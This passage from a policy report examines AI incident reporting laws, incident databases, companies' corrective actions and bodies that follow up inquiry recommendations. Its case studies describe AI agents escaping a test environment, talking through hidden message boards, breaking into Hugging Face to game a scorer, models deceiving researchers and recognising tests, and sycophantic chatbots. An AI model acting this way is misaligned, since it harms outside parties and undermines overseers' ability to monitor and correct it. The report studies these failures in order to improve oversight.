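SB 53 requires much less. According to the text on CounselStack, California's reporting form must include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reporting section doesn't require the recipients to act on them.

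New York's law requires the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. With a shorter deadline, the state learns of an incident sooner, but the company will usually know less about the cause when it reports.

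A company can fill in the short form before it understands what happened, and a small office can read it quickly. The form would work well as the first stage of a process that later required the company to report causes and fixes, as the EU code does. But when it is the only required stage, the state learns that something happened and finds out about causes and fixes only if it decides to ask.

Both states will publish very little. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California's annual summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and it can't include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the summary may help readers understand what models can do, but it won't identify the models involved. Customers therefore couldn't use it to choose a safer product, and researchers couldn't use it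 to check whether a company had the same incident twice.

### Corrective action is missing from the research too

Sidhu and colleagues divide incident governance into definitions, taxonomies, monitoring, reporting and analysis. They list open problems at every stage, but don't include a stage for checking what a company did after an incident. They also propose a detailed reporting template, which has fields for the system's earlier safeguards, the number of people affected and the suspected causes, but not for corrective action. The closest they come is a guideline that organisations should document changes made after deployment, such as updates to safeguards or operating procedures.

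This omission is a little surprising, since the paper describes preventing future incidents as the main goal of incident analysis. It is also understandable, because researchers can't compare fixes until they agree on what happened, and the paper found wide disagreement even about what an incident is. But when Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals, formal reporting procedures were in place almost everywhere, and respondents still rated evaluation as the stage they did worst. AI governance could easily end up in the same position if it builds the stages in order.

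The paper also surveyed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. This only weakly supports the prediction about reporting and follow-up, because published policies don't show everything a company does and the survey didn't look for procedures to check whether fixes had worked.

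### What the public databases can show

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from databases that anyone can search. The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began building in 2018, collects alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. The public can submit cases, and editors decide which to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that finds cases by scanning reputable news media. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also takes public submissions.

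These databases are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and they can reveal trends that no single company would notice. The Guardian relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The databases are much weaker evidence of how often something happens, since they depend on what journalists and volunteers notice. A lawsuit or a famous victim can put a rare failure in the news, while thousands of small errors in benefit decisions might never appear. There is also no clear way to count a fault that harms many people through one model, so one editor could record a single incident where another would record hundreds.

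Causes are even harder to establish, because a reporter can usually describe what a chatbot wrote but seldom has the activity logs, the model version or the instructions the developer gave it. Researchers have used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports (Sidhu and colleagues describe one attempt), but the results are at best hypotheses for someone with the logs to check. Two incidents can look alike in the news and have different causes, so the databases are of limited use for testing whether similar incidents recur at other companies.

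The databases' information about fixes has the same limits. If a company tells a reporter that it has fixed a problem, an editor can record the statement but can't test the old model against the new one. Companies don't have to tell a database anything, so when a case has no recorded response, the company may have done nothing or may have fixed the fault quietly.

### Liability and the reluctance to share

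McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but eight years later this had mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this mainly to legal liability. A person suing for damages has to show harm, and an incident record is by definition an account of harm, so a frank internal report could end up with the plaintiff's lawyers.

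Companies' legal risk seems to be growing. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the result. Product liability suits against OpenAI are also increasing. Companies still keep bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without being labeled "incident" or "harm".

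This account is plausible and comes from someone who has spent years asking companies for records, but liability can't be the whole explanation. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers also face large lawsuits after accidents, and aviation still shares a great deal. Legal protection explains part of the difference. European aviation law restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than safety, and keeps investigators separate from the regulator. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can both receive a company's account of an incident and fine the company. Competition also discourages sharing. Wei and Heim found that developers were reluctant to share technical details with rivals, and a change in liability law wouldn't remove that concern.

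The existing legal protections for AI incident reports are fairly limited. Signatories to the EU code recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts reports from public records requests, but neither rule by itself stops a plaintiff from asking a court for the company's own documents. A two-sentence report to California gives a plaintiff little to work with and an engineer at another company even less, while a root cause analysis under the EU code would be useful to both.

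McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't increase liability. This could get faults fixed, which many reporting systems fail to do. But other companies would learn nothing from it, and even the company's engineers might receive a requirement without being told what happened in the incident. They would find it harder to judge whether the fix addressed the cause, or whether a later team could safely remove it.

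### Starting with security incidents

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both usually see a benefit in it. Collecting records that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is much harder politically. McGregor points to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an American agency whose authority to publish data on dangerous products is still contested.

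A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9333, would take a similar approach. McGregor writes that its sponsors introduced it in mid-June 2026, and that it would define terms such as "vulnerability", "hazard" and "adverse event" and create a path to federal incident reporting, with voluntary starting points.

California law could make even a voluntary federal standard binding on some developers. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law.

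The drawback of starting with security is that many AI failures involve no attacker. A system that discriminates against job applicants and a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide both cause harm while working as their users would expect. McGregor acknowledges that security methods suit such cases poorly, and hopes governments will collect a broader range of reports once they have the capacity. They may, but an agency built around attacks could also keep treating other failures as outside its responsibility.

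### The case for disclosure

California made reports compulsory because, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, although leading developers had already adopted voluntary transparency, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. A voluntary system also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, since the company that reports most can look the most dangerous. That disadvantage shrinks if every developer has to report.

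Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers' proposals to go further than any current law and require reports of all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. But somebody would have to read all those reports. At the Dutch Company F, a successful reporting campaign produced so many that the safety manager chose cases by their titles, and AI systems with millions of users could produce far more.

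Identity theft complaints fell after the data breach laws took effect, which suggests that a duty to report can help even when the reports contain little of interest. The effect might be smaller for frontier AI because the reports are confidential and the definitions of a reportable incident cover only rare events.

California's first annual summary, which should provide official figures, is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. A low number could mean that few incidents met the definition or that companies failed to notice them, and a rise in later years could reflect better detection. The required reports don't include corrective action, so the Office of Emergency Services would have to ask the companies how many of the incidents led to a fix.

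## What have AI companies changed after their own incidents?

AI companies have changed quite a lot after their own incidents, often within days or weeks, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. It is much harder to find out whether they finished the slower work they promised, or whether it helped. Reporting laws don't cover this, so most of the evidence comes from company post-mortems and journalists. The questions for each of the four cases below are what the company promised, who had to do it and by when, who checked, and whether something similar happened again.

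### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its standard tests and a user trial looked good, but none of them measured flattery.

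OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics looked good. It also promised more hands-on testing and better automated tests. It set no deadlines and didn't say who would be responsible.

Unusually, OpenAI later published figures from real use. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave preliminary results from a random sample of ChatGPT's responses. Flattery was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest version of GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had withdrawn a different version of GPT-4o, so the figures don't measure the effect of the withdrawal.

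Transluce, an independent laboratory, later tested several generations of chatbots on simulated users in distress. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%. Encouraging a delusion is worse than flattery, but the two faults are closely related. The improvement seems real, but the promises of 2025 may have had little to do with it. OpenAI had replaced the model several times before these tests, and Platformer attributes the improvement partly to lawsuits over users' suicides.

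### Three faults in Claude, then three more

In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives exact dates for the repairs, most of which were in place by publication. To prevent similar faults, Anthropic also promised more sensitive quality tests, run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints, but it set no deadlines for this work.

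An earlier workaround had hidden another of the faults. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a problem in how the models choose each next word. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. For those eight months, Anthropic could have recorded the original corrective action as complete while the deeper fault remained.

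In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes, including a lower default for how much the model reasons and an instruction to write less. These causes differed from the earlier ones, but both times users noticed the decline before Anthropic's own tests confirmed it. The company's main promise seven months earlier had been better tests, so that work was either unfinished or not enough.

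### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
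|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the board or understand its importance. |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator rights on an internal service. | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
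| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. | Nothing. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about unusual activity started a wider investigation. | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

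The repair in early July was a clear example of single-loop learning. Engineers fixed the damaged service and restarted the tests within two days, but nobody with enough authority asked why isolated agents were talking to each other. The repair also wiped the message board, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July. Some of the staff who responded on 27 June already knew about the first board. The failure was mostly in getting word from the people who knew to the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges this weakness.

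### OpenAI's plan of 26 August

OpenAI plans to secure its research systems, monitor its agents, train models to behave better, and respond faster to incidents. The technical report lists 34 measures. Some were already in force, but others listed under "Changes made" were still in progress. None has a completion date or a named owner. For future incidents, OpenAI still had to specify which teams must take part and who may stop a test.

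A few of the measures are precise enough for an auditor to check. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in a test. If the most serious kind of alert goes off and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

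The 30-minute rule may be the most important change in the plan because it stops a test unless someone can show that continuing is safe. In June, a test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Reversing that default is closer to double-loop learning than anything in the July repair.

OpenAI also reported some evidence that the measures would work. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It found that agents in the same kind of test were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' models. Both results are useful, but the first probably makes the monitoring look better than it is. OpenAI had used lessons from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and they may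 not do as well on the next incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

OpenAI also slowed its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold eight days later. OpenAI estimated that monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The break-in was one reason for the pause. Another was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra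 in early September, so the delay to customers was fairly short.

Most of the checking was internal. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but a group of OpenAI's own safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed and oversaw the corrective work. The closest thing to an outside recommendation came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI released many of the details but didn't mention the computing power in its plan of action.

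### Six days on site

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail:

- OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
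- The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the main model involved. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems for it.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed.
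- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting the investigators but called the arrangement completely inadequate. They objected mainly that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They added that three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The investigators had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but acknowledged that it could have missed one.

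METR also needs companies to invite it back. It disclosed that its staff had worried about discouraging other developers from allowing such inquiries, and that this had affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigation board with a legal right to the evidence would face this pressure less directly, if at all.

The case for the inquiry is also strong. As Platformer noted, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning, which public incident databases almost never include, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps in their data, as a reader pointed out in reply to a critic on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. OpenAI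 had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the number later rose to about 1,300.

The extra access changed the findings. Most accounts had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scorer. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. Jackson and Ford reported that one of the investigators, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding had "shifted greatly" during the last visit. An inquiry that ended after the first two days might have published a worse explanation.

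Voluntary access was therefore clearly better than no outside inquiry, and METR, which had already called for independent investigations of such incidents, described it as an excellent precedent. The investigators could explain much of what the agents had done, but the most serious limit for follow-up was that the inquiry excluded OpenAI's 34 planned fixes. The investigators had no mandate to assess those fixes or to check later whether OpenAI had completed them.

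### A second pause and a shelved model

More incidents became public in September. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and the company did not disclose this for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what it expected. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), its second pause in three months.

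The next day, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and covers very different kinds of episodes, including failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have harmed anyone.

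Large totals are also easy to reach, since the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its test environment 1.5% of the time. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. (The real rate in ordinary tests is probably lower, because the task in those runs was impossible without getting out.)

These disclosures don't establish that OpenAI's fixes had failed. The incidents on government websites happened during the summer, perhaps many of them before the fixes were in place, and a company that starts looking through old records will find more incidents. There is weak evidence that the same kind of failure happened again after the plan. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, dates the pause to 20 September and attributes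 it partly to a test model that had again reached the internet. If that is right, then within a month of the plan the new isolation measures had either failed or not yet been adopted in that part of the company.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

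The decision is good evidence that a company will bear a cost for safety. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which customers value, and OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic. The decision is also the best public sign that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to block launches over problems such as deception. But the cost was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and another scandal then could have cost OpenAI more than a delay.

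The same decision suggests that the training measures in the August plan were incomplete. OpenAI was working to make its models more honest and to keep them within their assigned tasks, but GPT-6.1 Astra still failed on both. The check before release caught problems that training had not removed.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute

In the fourth case, also in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The project was unrelated to the test, and the institute reported that no harm resulted. The institute had given the model internet access and run the test without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it had to correct its own methods as well as examine the model.

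Anthropic later revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this and another incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios reported that the company's position in mid-August was that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements may refer to different models. The public learned of the pause only around the beginning of September, too late for outsiders to influence it. Mills reported that Anthropic also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, though it is unclear whether this was a response to the July test.

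In this case an outside body did check for a repeat: the institute put Claude models back into the same scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer models attacked less often, which is consistent with a successful fix. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from better detection of tests. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less, which suggests that a simple warning in the instructions would not have been enough.

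Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It is less clear than in the other three cases what the company promised to change and by when.

### Do AI companies keep their other safety promises?

Companies' records on earlier commitments give some idea of how far to trust such promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

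These scores depend on what companies have disclosed, so they are closer to a minimum than an estimate, as with the Thirlwall Inquiry's blank cells. Companies also made these general promises before anything had gone wrong, and they may take a promise more seriously after a public embarrassment, at least for a while.

Companies can also fail to keep promises that include numbers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of future, more capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that share. Outsiders had no way to measure the share, and they also can't check the 20% that OpenAI now estimates it uses for monitoring.

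A company can also withdraw a commitment. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and then paused some training that summer anyway. OpenAI's two pauses were also voluntary. Companies can therefore pause without a written commitment, but without one they can decide for themselves when a pause is long enough.

### How the six predictions are doing

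| Prediction | ChatGPT flattery | Claude faults | Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting is better organised than follow-up | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed | Unclear |
| 2. Quick technical fixes come first, and changes to releases or authority lag | Some support | Some support | Mostly against | Mostly against |
| 3. Companies seldom report whether a fix worked in real use | Against | Some support | Too early | Too early |
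| 4. Recommendations lapse if nobody has to reply | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| 5. Similar incidents recur at other companies | Some support | Unclear | Too early | Too early |
| 6. Action peaks and then fades | Unclear | Unclear | Too early | Too early |

The least accurate prediction was the one about quick fixes, which was that companies would be slow to change release schedules because doing so is expensive. In the two cases from 2026, companies paused training within weeks, and OpenAI shelved a release within three months, while some of its technical security work was unfinished. Those incidents may have been alarming enough to change the usual order. In the two milder cases from 2025, the companies withdrew or repaired the faulty software first and gave no dates for their other changes. Scoring the Hugging Face case properly would require a public list of which of the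 34 measures OpenAI had finished by 24 November, 90 days after it published the plan, and an updated list after a year.

The Hugging Face break-in provides mixed evidence on reporting and follow-up. As predicted, OpenAI's plan sets time limits for raising an alarm but none for completing the corrective work. However, the company's internal reporting was badly organised before the break-in, and that did more damage than any failure to follow up.

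OpenAI's figures on flattery count against the prediction that companies seldom publish results from real use. But they cover only one of the four cases, and it would take a majority to refute the prediction. The companies have until the summer of 2027 to publish such figures for the two later incidents. The prediction about recommendations hasn't been tested, because none of the four cases produced a set of outside recommendations, with or without a duty to reply.

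Transluce found that Grok 4.5, from a rival company, reinforced delusions in 36% of conversations more than a year after OpenAI's flattery problem became public. This falls within the period the prediction set for recurrence at another company, although the faults may not have the same cause. The incidents of summer 2026 came too close together to count as recurrence. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also broken into another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Platformer reported that Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, argued that his company should respond to the Hugging Face incident as if it were its own. A similar break-in by another company's agents in 2027 would suggest that the industry did not follow that advice.

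## Which institutions get recommendations carried out?

Recommendations are most likely to be carried out when a regulator orders the change or a legislature sets a deadline for it. Most investigators can't arrange either. Their own tools, such as public replies and trackers, are inexpensive and make neglect easier to notice, but there is little evidence that they lead to more recommendations being carried out. Australia's independent monitors may be the best compromise, although the evidence for them is testimony, without a comparison group. Proposals for AI investigation bodies have mostly focused on finding causes and contain much less about what happens afterwards.

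### Replies, trackers and priority lists

When the law requires recipients of a recommendation to reply in public, they break the law if they don't reply and must give reasons if they refuse. Complying takes little more than writing a letter. This requirement has a mixed record, since coroners have not received some of the replies they were due.

Some British inquiries have themselves tried to create a duty to respond. According to Ireton, the first recommendation of the Mid Staffordshire inquiry was that every recipient should announce how far it accepted the other recommendations, then report its progress each year. Years later, the expert panel reviewing the government's progress was still dissatisfied. The Infected Blood Inquiry gave the government 12 months to commit to its recommendations or explain each refusal in detail, and stayed open while it waited for the response. An inquiry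 loses its powers when it closes, so staying open keeps some pressure on the government, but the public pays for the extra months.

A public tracker can outlast the inquiry. The UK government updates its dashboards of inquiry recommendations every quarter, according to a letter from the building safety minister, Dixon (2026). Dixon says they cover inquiries "from 2024 onwards", although the Cabinet Office had planned to go back to 2004. One of the dates may be a mistake, but if 2024 is right, the dashboards will leave out Mid Staffordshire and most of the other inquiries whose neglected recommendations prompted the demand for a tracker.

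Ireton distinguishes oversight, in which the responsible bodies report their own progress, from scrutiny, in which someone independent checks it. The dashboards provide only oversight, so if a department exaggerates what it has done, the official record could hide its failure.

Outsiders can also track whether recommendations are carried out. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) assessed the 82 original recommendations of the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which examined the country's defences against cyberattack. After five years, policymakers had fully implemented about 35%, were close to implementing another 34% and were on track with 17%. The report nevertheless warned that the country's ability to protect itself was stalling, and in several areas slipping. The 35% is lower than the 43% of Roggow's aviation recommendations that addressees had completed, though the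 two sets of recommendations are too different for a close comparison. Wikimedia's public task lists are a more hopeful example of tracking, but nobody knows how its engineers would have performed without them.

The NTSB used a priority list, the Most Wanted List, to focus attention on a few problems until it retired the list after 2023. The list included its requests for safety management systems, flight recorders and data monitoring at small commercial operators. By January 2025, only the request for safety management systems had led to a rule, which came after the list was retired.

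A low success rate after years of publicity would not prove that listing recommendations was useless, because a board has most reason to list the ones that addressees have resisted. The main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk that addressees treat everything off the list as optional.

### Independent monitors

After the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, a royal commission recommended appointing an independent monitor to check whether its recommendations were carried out. The monitor had a team of four and reported to the state parliament every year for four years. Each department and agency responsible for carrying out recommendations appointed a senior liaison officer, so the team did not have to search for the right person. When a deadline passed, the monitor raised it with that officer first, and the prospect of a bad report to parliament gave the officer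 a reason to get the work done.

Other Australian inquiries have copied the arrangement. Monitors visit sites to see the work for themselves, an approach Ireton summarises as "don't tell me, show me". They also check whether a change is achieving its purpose, while most boards check only whether it was implemented.

Ireton reports that in some cases governments carried out 100% of the recommendations they had accepted. This is the best figure reported for any of these methods, but it leaves out rejected recommendations and comes from two witnesses to a House of Lords committee, one of whom, Neil Comrie, had been the bushfires monitor. A government that agrees to a monitor is probably more willing to act, and after a disaster as deadly as the bushfires it would have been under pressure even without one. The monitors may well have caused much of the success, but nobody has compared these inquiries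 with similar ones that had no monitor.

A monitor would add less than 5% to the cost of an average inquiry. Employing four people for four years, at an assumed £100,000 each a year, would cost £1.6 million. The UK government put the direct public cost of live inquiries at more than £130 million in 2023/24, or roughly £7 million for each of the 18 inquiries under way in 2024. Recent statutory inquiries took nearly five years on average, which brings the cost of each to about £36 million.

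An existing body can also check whether recommendations are carried out. Northern Ireland's audit office, which already had the legal powers and staff, is following up the inquiry into the failed heating subsidy. The Lords committee endorsed this approach for technical recommendations about public money, but warned that auditors would need different expertise and more resources to judge areas such as patient care.

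### Orders and legal deadlines

A regulator's order can work far faster than persuasion, as when the FAA responded quickly to the helicopter drownings in New York. In that case the FAA had the legal power to act and agreed that it should.

The power to order changes does not help if the regulator disagrees with the recommendation. The FAA, for example, could have required flight recorders for small operators years ago. Orders also have drawbacks. A regulator has to justify the cost of an order and may have to defend it in court, and companies may do only what it literally requires. If the order is wrong, every company has to make the same mistake.

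A legal deadline can make a reluctant regulator act, as the ADS-B In deal would if Congress passes it. But even reaching the deal took the Washington collision and long negotiations.

Deadlines work less well when missing them has no consequences. The European Commission and most member states, for example, missed theirs under the AI Act. AI developers may also replace a model several times before a legislature agrees on a date, so a legal deadline suits a lasting duty, such as testing every fix within 90 days, better than a change to one model.

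### Britain's choice between a committee and an oversight body

The House of Lords committee that examined inquiries in 2024 called for a new parliamentary committee to follow up recommendations (UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024)), rather than monitors on the Australian model or a legal duty on public bodies to respond. This Public Inquiries Committee would question ministers and officials, publish a tracker (perhaps with traffic-light grades), and look for failures that several inquiries had found. It would also cover major inquests.

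Lord Norton, who chaired the Lords committee, told MPs in June 2026 that a dedicated committee would build up a memory of past inquiries without being distracted by other business. He said it could also compare inquiries, whereas a monitor follows only one, and the public would know where to take a complaint. His committee had concentrated on changes that did not need legislation, because an earlier government had promised to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" and never did (House of Commons).

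INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, wants a national oversight mechanism independent of Parliament. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote, INQUEST's representative Rosanna Ellul argued that Parliament lacks the capacity and institutional memory to track every inquiry. Parliament's poor record of following up inquiries supports the charity's case, but Norton in effect replies that no committee was responsible for following them up.

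Whether a parliamentary committee or an independent body should follow up recommendations depends heavily on staffing. The thirty health inquiries in the Thirlwall table made an average of about 47 recommendations each. If the 18 inquiries under way in 2024 produce as many, a committee will have about 850 new ones to follow. MPs could not check that many in hearings, although a committee with a permanent research staff might manage it. A committee can also summon a minister to explain a failure in public, which an outside body might find harder. Both could be used, with an independent body doing the checking and a committee questioning ministers about what it found.

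Much of this work currently falls to survivors and bereaved families, who often campaigned for the inquiry. The Lords committee called it "an unfair burden" to rely on them as the only independent check.

The government replied in February 2025 and accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations, by the count of the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025). The other three concerned follow-up. The first asked ministers to carry out the unfinished recommendations of the 2014 Lords committee, which the government said it was still considering. The second asked Parliament to monitor what happened to the 2024 report, and the third proposed the new committee. The government said both were for Parliament to decide. Norton welcomed the reply as agreeing with "all our principal recommendations" (UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025)).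 That is a generous reading, although the government later promised to engage positively with a new committee if Parliament created one.

Progress since then has been slow. A former member of the Lords committee raised the idea again in January 2026 (House of Lords' *Public Inquiries Costs*), and in March Dixon wrote that work on oversight arrangements was continuing. By June Simon Hoare, who chairs an existing Commons committee on public administration, had said that the role "looks like it will fall to this Committee" and that talks with the government and parliamentary authorities were still under way.

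Neither a dedicated committee nor a national oversight body seems to have been set up by late 2026. Giving the work to the existing committee, as the Infected Blood Inquiry had asked, would be quick and cheap. But that committee has other duties, so it couldn't give the work the undivided attention that Norton considered the main advantage of a new one.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigation board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security the next year. Its members were government officials and private experts, and their task was to review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) explains that the board was loosely modelled on the NTSB. Unlike the NTSB,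 it was only an advisory committee and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

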